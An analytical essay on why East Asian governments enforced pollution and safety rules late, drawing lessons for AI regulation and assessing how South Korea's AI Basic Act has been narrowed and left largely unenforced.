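Environmental protests in Taiwan more than doubled in 1986, the year before the end of martial law, under which the government banned social movements. The protesters' most important early victory also came under martial law. In 1985 the American company Du Pont applied to build a $160 million titanium dioxide plant near Lukang, the largest foreign investment Taiwan had been offered. The economics ministry approved it in thirteen days, too fast to study its effects properly. Residents fought the plan until Du Pont cancelled it in March 1987.

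Most protesters had tried official routes first. In a sample of 108 disputes from 1982 to 1988, residents petitioned the authorities in 69 cases and went to court in 20. But local governments had little money or expertise, few people trusted the courts, and most members of parliament had not faced election since leaving the mainland. Terao calls this an "institutional vacuum". Using force was hard on protesters and often illegal, but it got them a faster response.

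Protest could win very large payments. In September 1988, heavy rain washed contaminated water out of a treatment plant at Taiwan's Linyuan petrochemical complex. Residents forced their way in the next month and shut the plant down. Two days later, the complex's eighteen companies agreed to pay them NT$1.3 billion under an agreement that released the companies from legal responsibility. After another leak in 1989, residents surrounded the plant and won a promise of a hospital and jobs, but no payments to individuals. Settlements depended on each side's bargaining power at the time and sometimes had little to do with who was at fault. After copper turned oysters green in 1986, for example, farmers made the state power company pay, but investigators later traced the copper to scrap-metal firms.

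Taiwan founded its Environmental Protection Administration in August 1987. In 1992 it passed a law on mediating pollution disputes, drawing on Japan's experience. Of 107 cases that local councils accepted for mediation between 1993 and 1999, only 21 ended in agreement. Ordinary complaints were probably more important. The authorities received 93,555 in 1999 and could act on some before they led to blockades. Terao finds that serious disputes became less common from 1993, and partly credits environmental groups, which had learned to propose alternatives to the projects they opposed.

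### Why enforcement tightened

Rising income may partly explain the timing of Korea's reforms. Heo cites the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, who found in 1991 that sulphur dioxide and smoke increase as countries grow, peak when income reaches about $5,000 per person and then fall, which is the usual evidence for "grow first, clean up later". Korea's average income reached $6,250 in 1991, so the timing of its reforms roughly fits this pattern. But income rises fairly smoothly, whereas Korean enforcement moved in jumps. Greater wealth did not settle the argument inside the government either. Ten years after Kim Hak-ryeol's outburst, average income had nearly doubled, but economic ministries were still saying that Korea could not afford environmental protection if growth slowed, which a government can say at any level of income.

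Disasters explain the jumps better. The Ulsan poisoning sped up the creation of the environmental agency in 1979. In January 1994, hundreds of thousands of people in Masan and Changwon noticed that their tap water smelled foul, a problem local officials had tried to hide. President Kim Young-sam gave the agency control of water quality, and that December the agency became a full ministry. Some accounts date the ministry to 1990, when the agency's head gained a seat in the cabinet. Disasters did not always lead to stricter rules. When people near the Onsan metalworks fell ill in 1985, the government responded mainly by moving them away.

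Disasters led to more change when people could punish those responsible. In March 1991 an electronics factory owned by Doosan, one of Korea's conglomerates, spilled phenol, a poisonous chemical, into the Nakdong River, which supplied about 10 million people. Heo gives the amount as 30 tonnes and You as about 300. The environmental agency ordered the factory to close for 30 days. The trade ministry asked for a shorter closure, and the head of the Economic Planning Board let the factory reopen after 14 days because it made over 80 per cent of the electronic parts that other Korean factories assembled for export. The factory leaked again five days after production resumed.

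Twenty years earlier the matter might have ended there, but Korea had begun to democratise in 1987, and people now marched in the streets and boycotted Doosan's beer. The environment minister and Doosan's chairman resigned, and the agency soon gained some of the construction ministry's powers over water. In *An overview of Korean environmental law*, Cho adds that many former democracy campaigners became environmental activists, so the new groups had experienced leaders.

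The timing in Taiwan also supports democratisation as the explanation. Kinne (2004), in *Regulatory Diversification and the Monitoring State*, reports 1,211 local protests against air pollution between 1980 and 1996, 90 per cent of them after martial law ended. But neither elected politicians nor the governments of the transition always sided with residents. Korea's ruling party passed five pollution laws and a basic environmental law in 1990 while the opposition was boycotting parliament over an unrelated issue. In the same year Taiwan's government approved a new petrochemical plant in Kaohsiung, although 59 per cent of voters in a local referendum had opposed it and protesters had blocked the refinery gate for about two years. Opponents did secure spending on pollution control, which took about 16 per cent of the construction budget.

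Foreign pressure seems to have come too late to start the process. At the 1972 United Nations environment conference, Korea's delegate asked that rich countries' environmental measures not harm poor countries' exports. Kinne thinks Taiwan responded first to its own citizens and only later to foreign opinion, although it had lost its UN seat in 1971 and badly wanted to look like a modern state. Trade became a stronger motive in the 1990s, when Korean officials feared that importers would set rules on how factories made their goods. Growth-first governments find it much easier to support safety rules that also create an industry, and the Korean officials responded with industrial policy. Between 1992 and 1996 the government put 66.7 billion won into environmental technology and firms added 82.4 billion, with the aim of matching the leading industrial countries by 2001 and exporting the technology.

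I would attribute most of the tightening to disasters and democratisation together. Disasters determined when the rules tightened, and democratisation made it dangerous for politicians to ignore them. Higher incomes helped to pay for the equipment. It is less certain how much the tightening achieved. Sulphur dioxide in Korean cities fell during the 1980s but stayed above the national standard, and in 1990 only four of nineteen monitoring points on the main rivers met their targets. In You's view, regulation was still mostly cosmetic after 1990. Moon, writing in 2004, found that the economic side almost always won disputes between ministries.

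### Safety at work and in public places

Korea's accidents show that democracy and wealth do not by themselves close the gap between law and practice. In June 1995 the Sampoong department store in Seoul collapsed and killed 502 people. Its owners had altered the building illegally and bribed officials. In April 2014 the ferry Sewol capsized while carrying far too much cargo, and 304 people died, most of them schoolchildren. In both cases safety rules existed and people broke them. Parliament passed a Disaster Control Act within weeks of the collapse. After the ferry sank, the government created a safety ministry, which the next administration abolished in 2017.

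Campaigners then sought a law to punish managers personally. Lim recounts in *Stronger 'Serious Accident Corporate Punishment Act'* that calls for such a law returned after each prominent death, including those of a worker at Seoul's Guui Station and others at coal-fired power plants. According to Park in *Serious Accident Punishment Act, Government Trying to Lower Severity*, the government at first preferred to strengthen the existing safety law, and the parties argued over how long smaller firms should have to prepare. Kim and Jeon report in *Passage of Serious Accident Punishment Act in Plenary Session* that the bill passed in January 2021 by 164 votes to 44, with 58 abstentions.

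The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) makes business owners, senior managers and public officials liable if they neglect their safety duties and people are hurt as a result. It covers public buildings and transport as well as workplaces, so it would apply to another disaster like Sampoong or Sewol. It took effect for larger employers in January 2022 and for workplaces with fewer than 50 employees in January 2024, after an attempt to postpone the later date failed. The title of Asia Economy's *8.3 Million Jobs at 830,000 Small Businesses at Risk* reflects employers' concern about the extension to small workplaces.

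Did fewer people die? Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives the labour ministry's figures for the first nine months of each year:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace deaths, January to September | 510 | 459 | 443 | 457 | 366 |

Deaths fell by 28 per cent over the whole period, but most of the decline came in the last year. In January 2026, Financial News (2026) was still reporting that accidents had hardly decreased since the act. Deaths rose slightly in 2025, the first full year in which the act covered small workplaces. The series begins in the year the act took effect, so it has no earlier figures for comparison.

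The fall in 2026 came four years after the act, so the act alone probably did not cause it. More inspections are a likelier cause. NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026) links the drop to tighter supervision after the government declared "war" on industrial accidents. Deaths in construction fell by 60, to 150, while those in manufacturing rose by 13, to 132, partly because a factory fire killed 14 workers in March. One good year is limited evidence, and because these figures are not adjusted for hours worked, a slump in building could also have contributed to the fall.

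South Korean courts have been lenient so far. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports on 39 executives and managers whose convictions over serious industrial accidents became final in the first half of 2026. The accidents killed 38 workers. One of the 39 went to prison and 36 received suspended sentences.

Korea has since added financial penalties and staff. In October 2026 parliament approved fines of up to 5 per cent of operating profit for firms with frequent workplace deaths, as Choi (최, 2026) reports in *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*. Employers had fought the plan for a year. An industry federation quoted in Asia Economy's *Business Community Questions Effectiveness of 'Comprehensive Labor Safety Measures' in Preventing Accidents* warned that such penalties could decide whether a company survives. Their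 opposition is encouraging by the test of the 1980s, because employers evidently expect the government to collect the fines. A separate law creates local labour inspectors, mainly for workplaces with fewer than 30 employees, according to Kim, Cho and colleagues in *National Assembly passes Labour Inspector Act*. Small firms became liable for serious accidents in 2024, before the state provided inspectors specifically for the smallest of them. The order was the same in 1963, though the delay is now much shorter.

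### Would the same delay be safe with AI?

Kim Hak-ryeol's bet was reasonable under some conditions. Suppose that enforcing a pollution rule costs one unit of money at the end of each year, and that a country can invest the money at a return of 10 per cent instead. If it delays enforcement for ten years, it ends up with

1.1⁹ + 1.1⁸ + … + 1.1 + 1 = (1.1¹⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 15.9 units

Delay is worthwhile if the cleanup and the harm people suffer in the meantime come to less than 15.9 units, valued at the end of the ten years. At a return of 3 per cent the limit is only 11.5, so a country with very profitable investments has a stronger case for waiting.

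This calculation holds only if later spending can repair the damage. If each year of delay carries a 2 per cent chance of a permanent disaster, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. As in Jones's second model, the same 6 or 8 per cent growth that helped to justify dirty air in 1971 would then be a reason for caution with a technology that might do irreparable damage.

Cleaning up later reversed only part of the harm from pollution, and it came too late for many people. Sulphur dioxide leaves the air soon after factories stop emitting it, but the people of Onsan lost their homes, and a sixteen-year-old who worked in a thermometer factory died of mercury poisoning in 1988.

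AI harms vary at least as much. A bank that finds its loan model has rejected applicants unfairly can correct the model and reconsider them, although some will already have lost a house or a business. Legal duties on risky uses of this kind could plausibly start weak and be strengthened later, as in Korea, with harm similar in kind to that of pollution. But nobody can recall a frontier model once its developer has published its parameters and others have copied them. If someone used such a model to make a biological weapon, the first disaster might be far too large to serve as a warning.

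Victims of pollution could also smell it and knew roughly where it came from, so they could protest at the factory gate, though Taiwan's oyster farmers blamed the wrong company. A rejected loan applicant may not know that AI was involved, and the people whom a frontier model harms may live in another country, with no vote where its developer is based. Protest would therefore be a much weaker substitute for inspection with AI. This makes the early AI rules most worth enforcing the ones that produce information, such as disclosure, record-keeping and incident reports, because they let victims and journalists find out about harms and their sources, which residents of Linyuan could see for themselves.

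AI should be easier to monitor than Taiwan's tens of thousands of factories, because a country with a handful of frontier developers could assign a team of inspectors to each. Taiwan's state oil company shows how quickly a government can act when it has only one firm to instruct. But a handful of firms can also become too valuable to shut down. Doosan's factory reopened early because exporters needed its parts, and a national AI champion whose models run in banks, hospitals and ministries would have an even stronger case for being allowed to keep operating.

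Korea's experience offers some support for the hope that a weak law is at least a start. Parliament replaced the 1963 act in 1977 and its successor in 1990, but the officials remained and gained influence. A staff of five in 1967 grew into a bureau, then an agency and finally a ministry, and Heo shows how they used each accident to argue for more staff and wider powers. For a framework law like Korea's AI Basic Act, the strictness of the first duties may matter less than whether the law creates a permanent office whose staff want to enforce them. But building an environmental agency with a seat in the cabinet took Korea 27 years and relied on a series of disasters that the country could survive.

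## How performance targets decide which rules Chinese officials enforce

Voters and protesters did much to tighten pollution law in Korea and Taiwan. China's leaders face no contested elections, yet in the 2000s local officials began to enforce environmental rules they had long ignored. The central government had changed what officials had to achieve to win promotion. Alex Wang (2013) points out in *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy* that the laws themselves had hardly changed.

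Beijing needs a way to influence local officials because it governs largely through them. Local governments account for almost 70 per cent of public spending, according to *Local Governance in China*. According to FPRI (2024), most scholars think the system for evaluating officials, or cadres, best explains what local governments do, including when they disregard central policy.

### From goal to binding target

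Edin (2003), in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, describes the system at the local level, based on seven months of fieldwork in twelve prosperous coastal counties in the late 1990s. The government head and party secretary of each township signed performance contracts with the county above them. The contracts listed many targets, but missing some mattered far more than missing others.

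| Kind of target | Examples | If an official misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Pollution, before 2006 | Few consequences |
| Hard | Industrial output, profits, taxes sent to the county | Smaller bonus, lower ranking |
| Veto | Birth quotas, public order | The year's other achievements count for nothing |

Hard and veto targets are numbers that officials must meet to win promotion or avoid punishment. One Shandong township had to produce output worth 700 million yuan and make 54 million in profit, and its contract even named a factory for fire-resistant bricks. In a Zhejiang county, a single demonstration of more than 50 people could cancel a leader's good results for the year. In Taiwan, a crowd at the factory gate could force a polluter to pay. Under a contract like the Zhejiang one, a crowd like that also threatened the local leader's career, which gave him reason both to settle the complaint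 and to keep people off the street.

### Why officials ignore the rest

*Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) examines how local officials knew which policies they could safely ignore. Officials made villagers pay taxes, cremate their dead and limit births, but neglected policies against excessive charges and the use of force, which were harder to measure. Their performance contracts included birth quotas but not the ban on force, so an official who used force to meet a quota could fulfil his contract while breaking another central policy.

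O'Brien and Li trace this selective enforcement to three features of the system. Each level of government managed the leaders of the level directly below, so a township head had to please the county more than Beijing. The mass campaigns of the Mao era, which had exposed officials to criticism from villagers, were over. And the performance contracts favoured targets that superiors could quantify.

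Edin argues that Beijing's control over local leaders had grown since the 1980s, and that policies such as reducing the burden on peasants failed mainly because they conflicted with goals Beijing cared about more. Commenting later on Zhou's work, O'Brien suggests that the system may depend on officials ignoring many of their instructions, because no local government could carry out all of them.

If officials fail to enforce a new safety rule because compliance is hard to measure, better monitoring should help. If they fail to enforce it because it is a low priority, monitoring will achieve little until Beijing makes the rule a binding target. Pollution control provides a test of both explanations, because the government made it a higher priority first and improved monitoring later.

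### Does growth really decide careers?

Many economists have described Chinese politics as a contest in which leaders of similar regions compete for promotion and the one with the fastest growth wins. An official who enforced a safety rule that slowed local industry would then damage their own career. In the best-known study supporting this idea, *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) followed top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that better economic performance made promotion more likely and dismissal less likely.

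Later work has weakened the case, especially for senior posts. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, studied party rank instead. Good Authority's *How to get ahead in China's Communist Party* quotes their main result that strong growth did not lead to higher rank at any party congress of the reform era. Education, provincial revenue collection and ties to top leaders did matter. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, which covers provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, also finds that work ties with central leaders helped while economic performance did not.

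The evidence that growth helps officials get promoted is stronger at lower levels of government, according to the literature summary in *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016), though even there good performance did not always bring a promotion. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, found no correlation between growth and promotion among leaders of prefectures, the regions between province and county. He also reanalysed five earlier papers and concluded that their results for prefectures depended on debatable choices of method. He did find some evidence of a promotion contest among county leaders.

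Binding targets could still govern officials' behaviour even if growth does not decide who is promoted. Revenue collection, which helped careers in Shih and colleagues' data, was itself a hard target in every place Edin visited. A veto target disqualifies officials who miss it. If nearly everyone reports meeting it, it cannot explain who is promoted, although the fear of missing it may affect what every official does. In one Zhejiang county, evaluators rated 351 of 357 officials as competent or excellent, which leaves little variation to correlate with promotion or any other outcome.

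Officials also invent some of the success they report. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang found in *The Limits of Meritocracy* that mayors who reported good results in enforcing the one-child policy were more likely to win promotion, but results on a measure the mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. Officials can manipulate growth figures too. From 1999 to 2016 China's economy grew by an average of 9.33 per cent a year in the national statistics, 11.06 per cent in the provinces' figures and 11.73 per cent in the prefectures'. Since the regions make up the country, a gap that size suggests that many local governments exaggerated their growth.

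### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 the central government made safety a target by giving each province ceilings on deaths in different categories of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could hold back officials' promotions. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings and found far more totals just below a ceiling than just above it.

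Honest counts would be unlikely to cluster just below the ceiling. If deaths occur independently and a province expects 400 of them, chance alone will move the total by about √400, or 20, in a typical year. A province that aimed for a ceiling of 400 would exceed it about half the time. To cut that risk to roughly 2.5 per cent, it would have to bring expected deaths down to about 362, since 362 + 2 × √362 ≈ 400. Cautious provinces would therefore have totals spread over a wide range below the ceiling. A cluster right under it suggests that someone stopped counting deaths, although officials could also have produced one by closing dangerous sites in December when the total neared the ceiling.

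Fisman and Wang also found that deaths fell more in provinces that extended the incentive to city officials. This suggests that the targets led to some real safety work, but the finding relies on the same reported deaths. Coal mining provides some further evidence that safety improved. Reported coal mine deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to about 2,400 in 2010, while output roughly doubled. Local governments certainly hid some accidents, but they would have had to hide thousands more deaths each year than before to account for the whole decline. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman said that anyone who sets such incentives should expect inspectors both to make things safer and to manipulate the performance measures.

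### Clean water upstream of the monitor

Rivers allow a better test, because a monitoring station detects only the pollution released upstream of it. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compares factories just upstream and just downstream of 161 stations. The government chose the sites in the 1990s, when it used the readings for science, and it chose them mainly for the river's depth, speed and width. In 2003 the environment ministry set water-quality targets for the stations, and the readings began to count towards officials' promotions. Governors signed contracts with the central government and passed the targets down to prefectures and counties.

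The researchers placed 17,726 industrial firms along the rivers and estimated

productivity = α₁ × Down + α₂ × Dist + α₃ × (Down × Dist) + industry and station effects

Down is 1 for a firm downstream of the station and 0 for one upstream, and Dist is the firm's distance from the station. The two distance terms allow productivity to change gradually along the river on each side of the station. α₁ then measures the jump in productivity at the station, where only the monitoring should differ.

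Polluting firms just upstream produced over 24 per cent less from the same inputs than those just downstream. They also released over 57 per cent less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break the waste down. Upstream firms had bought treatment equipment and changed how they worked after local governments threatened to shut them down.

Several details point to promotion incentives as the cause of the productivity gap. The gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries. It was found mainly in cities whose leaders could still hope for promotion. It affected only firms within a few kilometres of the station, since pollution released further upstream had largely dispersed before reaching it. Upstream firms also paid higher emission fees than downstream firms, although the downstream firms polluted more.

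The targets did improve water quality. From 2002 to 2007 the average reading rose by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale, and national industrial COD emissions began to fall after 2003. But the readings come from the places where officials concentrated their efforts, so they overstate the gain elsewhere. He and colleagues estimate that China's regulation of industrial COD cost more than 800 billion yuan between 2000 and 2007. This estimate is rougher than their estimate of the productivity gap. Data on productivity and emissions came from separate surveys with few firms in common, so the researchers could not track both pollution cuts and lost output in the same factories.

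Targeting a single pollutant also distorted enforcement. Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that rules for the Yangtze focused on chemical oxygen demand (COD) and gave officials little reason to reduce more harmful pollutants such as petroleum. Because the rules were stricter in some places than others, polluting activity also moved upstream, where its waste could harm more people on the way to the sea.

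### What better monitors changed

He and colleagues found a larger gap around automated water stations than around manual ones, which suggests that officials had been altering manual figures instead of cleaning the river. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) showed how much this kind of manipulation could matter by using the exact day on which each city automated its air monitoring. A new instrument should not change the air itself, so a jump in the reported figures on that day shows how far the old ones were wrong.

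Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter (35/135). Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, so people had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the official data. Differences between instruments could in principle explain some of the jump, but it is hard to see why they would all have made the old readings lower, which suited local officials.

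When automated monitoring stopped officials from simply writing down lower pollution readings, many cleaned the air around the monitors. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite data to measure pollution across the country. After automation, air within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 per cent cleaner than air in unmonitored areas, but the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant. Signs of industrial activity became 10.1 per cent less likely near the monitors. Official documents in seventy-two cities openly set out measures for those areas, such as traffic restrictions. Air near the monitors also became more humid, which fits reports that officials sprayed water around the sensors to lower the readings.

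Officials in Xi'an went further and stuffed cotton or gauze into the air samplers, removing it when the readings looked suspiciously low. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021) reports that Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann still found significant differences between readings from local governments' monitors and those from monitors at American embassies and consulates.

In 2016 the environment ministry took control of air monitors from city governments and hired six private companies to run them. It paid the companies itself and assigned each one cities scattered across several provinces, so that none would grow too close to local officials. But cities could still buy other services from these companies. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began buying more often from the company that ran their own monitors. The chance of such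 a contract in any quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to contracts with the other five companies, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

After a city signed one of these contracts, its monitors recorded cleaner air, but satellites showed no improvement. The city also punished fewer firms for air pollution within 15 kilometres of a monitor. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned. The range is wide because cities chose when to sign and satellites measure ground-level pollution imprecisely. The link with careers is clearer, since leaders young enough for another promotion (57 or under at the next National People's Congress) drove the increase in contracts, while those aged 58 or over showed no such change.

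### Why campaigns fade

Chinese governments often enforce neglected rules by campaign. Higher officials declare a problem urgent, send inspectors and order closures for a limited time, then turn to other problems. Before the 2008 Olympics, Beijing closed factories and took cars off the roads. The air improved for the Games, but much of the improvement had disappeared by late 2009.

Whether a firm obeys a rule depends on whether the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is larger than what the firm saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a power plant saves 2 million yuan a year by switching off its pollution filter and would face a fine of 5 million. It will run the filter only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 40 per cent. An inspection campaign may raise that chance from 10 to 60 per cent, but when the inspectors leave, the plant again has reason to switch the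 filter off. Penalties that last, such as the loss of a licence, would work better than more visits in one summer.

Campaigns have lasting effects when they fund things that are hard to undo. China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 changed pollution reduction from a soft target to a hard one, and Alex Wang describes what followed. The share of coal plants with pollution-control equipment rose from 10 to 86 per cent, one province went from two wastewater plants to more than 100, and officials closed about 70 gigawatts of small power plants. But some local governments falsified data, plants turned off their new equipment, and closed factories secretly reopened. Building a treatment plant is visible to superiors and counts as investment, which raises an official's growth figures, while running it every day costs money and is much harder for superiors to see.

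Wang thinks Beijing made environmental protection a priority chiefly because it supported growth and social stability, on which the party bases its claim to rule. A safety rule that served neither would have been less likely to become a binding target.

### When a target produces real enforcement

A simple comparison explains most of these results. Let w be the damage to an official's career from missing a target, r the burden of meeting it honestly, and f the burden of faking it, including the risk of getting caught. If w is smaller than both r and f, he ignores the rule. Otherwise he chooses whichever of r and f is smaller. Linking water readings to promotion raised w, and automating the monitors raised f. But officials then found easier ways to get good readings, first by cleaning only the air around the monitor and later by doing business with the company that ran it. Officials enforce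 what their superiors rank highly and measure, but they reduce the harm itself only where faking the measurement is harder.

The comparison also depends on the official's career stage and on public attention. An official near retirement has little w to lose. Yang and colleagues found that cleaning around the monitors was more pronounced in provinces where the public was less engaged with environmental issues, so citizens can raise f even without a vote. The system has changed since Edin's fieldwork. Zhen Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that the ranking of soft, hard and veto targets no longer explains how officials behave under Xi. The monitor contracts of 2016 to 2018 suggest that promotion still shaped enforcement in Xi's first years, but they do not show which targets now count most.

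For AI, the easiest targets to check would be simple facts, such as whether a company has registered its chatbot or labelled its output. A growth-first government could enforce those well while leaving the danger of its frontier models almost unexamined. That danger is difficult to measure even for honest evaluators, and developers usually know much more about their models than officials do. Incident reports could help close this gap, but only if governments don't use them to set a ceiling on incidents, like the one on accidental deaths. Officials whose promotion depended on few AI incidents would want companies to report as few as possible. It would be safer to judge officials by how many of the incidents discovered by outsiders were already in their files.

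## South Korea's AI law, from statute to enforcement

South Korea's AI Basic Act is an early test of whether a developmental state will enforce an AI law any sooner than Korea enforced its 1963 pollution law. The act is a framework law, which sets principles and leaves most duties to later rules. Parliament passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Before it took effect, the government narrowed the duties and postponed nearly all the penalties. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have fined anyone under the act or ordered any firm to change its behaviour.

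### A law mostly about promotion

When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the vote, it first listed new national bodies for AI, then support for research, training data and data centres, and then a "trust foundation" for riskier systems. Of the amended act's 46 articles, 17 support technology and industry, while six put duties on AI firms, according to the list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that lawmakers say 80 to 90 per cent of the act is about promotion.

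*Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024), published before the vote, links this emphasis to Korea's long history of treating information technology as a source of economic growth. It argues that Koreans tend to debate regulation as a choice between staying competitive and preventing harm.

The science ministry enforces the AI law, but it also promotes the industry and is responsible for its success. It has much more influence than the weak health ministry that lost an argument over pollution to the pilot agency in 1971, in front of other ministers. But any conflict between promotion and enforcement now arises inside a single ministry, where outsiders will find it harder to see which one takes priority.

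### Thirteen months of narrowing

At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, industry representatives asked for two to three years without penalties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The ministry missed its June deadline for a draft enforcement decree and published one on 8 September. The ministry followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and promised a period of guidance before any fines, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports.

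In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy counsel Kyoungsic Min wrote that this draft made the law's regulatory side "largely symbolic". Min notes that the act allows the government to add new areas of high-impact AI by decree, but the ministry added none. The draft also excused companies that build services on another developer's AI from taking separate measures if that developer had already met its obligations. Min quotes ministry documents that describe the delay in fines as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

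At that stage the ministry had offered to postpone only fines. On 29 October Hwang Jeong-a, a member of the governing Democratic Party, urged the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, to relax the rules on investigations as well. Bae replied that he was considering it, Asia Business Daily reports. A revised draft on 12 November set a grace period of at least one year, during which violations would go unpunished. It also gave the ministry 30 days to tell a firm whether its system counted as high-impact.

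Lee mentions a lawmaker who wanted to go further and proposed waiting until January 2029. Lee also mentions a December survey by the industry group Startup Alliance, in which 98 per cent of 101 AI startups said they weren't ready to comply. Startups had an obvious interest in saying so, but the ministry had also given them little time to prepare, because it was still changing the decree two months before the law took effect.

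### What firms have to do

The most detailed account of the final duties comes from a Korean law firm, in Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

| Duty | What the firm must do | First penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Tell users that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Labelling | Mark output as AI-generated | Corrective order |
| High-impact AI | Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, keep records for five years | Corrective order |
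| Local representative | Appoint one in Korea, if the firm is foreign and large | Fine of up to 30 million won |

The maximum fine is about $20,300, including for firms that ignore a corrective order. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that firms are fined only if they ignore such an order, but the law firms Cooley and Shin & Kim say that failing to notify users is itself punishable.

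Labelling rules depend on where the output goes, and most firms can follow them cheaply. According to Digital Today, a chatbot can show a notice or logo on the screen. If users can download or share the output, the firm must either add a mark people can see or hear, or tell users once and embed a machine-readable mark. Deepfakes always need a label that people will clearly recognise.

Duties on high-impact AI could cost more, but they apply to very few systems. The act covers ten areas: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of schoolchildren. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) translates the list in full. Digital Today reports that the decree excludes systems where a person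 takes part in the final decision. In January 2026 the government told reporters that no domestic service qualified as high-impact, though Jie notes that cars that can drive themselves in most conditions without human help might qualify later.

This exclusion matters because people tend to approve what a machine recommends. If a loan officer accepts nearly every score an AI produces, the officer's signature gives the applicant little protection. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, argued in November that regulators need to ask how much the AI's assessment influenced the result, and that the criteria for judging this are still unclear.

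김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that Kang also described a gap for loans. The act applies to firms that "provide" AI, so a bank that builds its own screening model could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and has no duty to tell applicants about the model. Kang said the law should rule out this argument, but did not say that courts would accept it. Employers want the act narrowed. 박 (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that a business federation asked for 19 changes to the act and objected to treating AI used only inside a company the same as AI offered to customers.

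### A threshold above everyone

The act requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a risk management system and report the results to the science minister. Digital Today reports that the government wrote these requirements with a loss of control over highly advanced AI in mind. The requirements apply only to systems that were trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, use cutting-edge technology, and could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights.

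The threshold counts all the operations used in training. Min and Lee both describe it as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but Shin & Kim, Cooley and Digital Today give the cumulative figure. The Korean threshold is ten times the European Union's, which is 10²⁵. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the European threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the Korean one after about 17 trillion.

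According to Jie, the government believed in January 2026 that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Some models may still have used 10²⁶ operations, since officials could have decided that they failed one of the other two conditions. Frontier training compute has grown so fast that some models have very probably passed the threshold by now, but developers rarely publish their totals, and the ministry does not appear to have named any model that meets all three conditions. Korea's frontier duty is in force, but there is no sign that any developer has had to comply with it.

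Korean developers may reach the compute threshold fairly soon. The government's planned frontier project is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cautious assumption, together they would perform 10¹⁹ a second and reach 10²⁶ in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A single training run of that length could put a state-funded model over the threshold. The ministry would then have to decide whether its own national champion also meets the other two conditions, both of which leave it plenty of discretion.

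ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, which criticises the act from industry's side, recommends that parliament drop the compute test because training compute does not reliably predict risk. It proposes that officials test models already in use instead. This would catch dangerous models that needed little compute to train, but only after people had started using them. A compute threshold lets a regulator ask questions before release, so there is a good case for using both.

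### Has Korea suspended inspections too?

Accounts differ on what the grace period covers. Cooley mentions only a delay in fines. Jie says the government will not investigate at all. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, says officials will "generally" defer both investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious harm.

According to Digital Today, the ministry said on 21 January 2026 that it would investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. This supports the exporters' guide. Shin & Kim, citing the ministry's releases, add that the suspension also covers corrective orders. Much of the disagreement probably comes from timing, since the ministry at first offered to defer fines and extended the deferral to investigations after the pressure in parliament that autumn.

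Suspending inspections matters more than suspending fines. If the ministry inspected without fining, it would at least learn which firms were complying and where the rules did not work. Instead it has a help desk, which keeps consultations confidential and hears only from firms that choose to ask.

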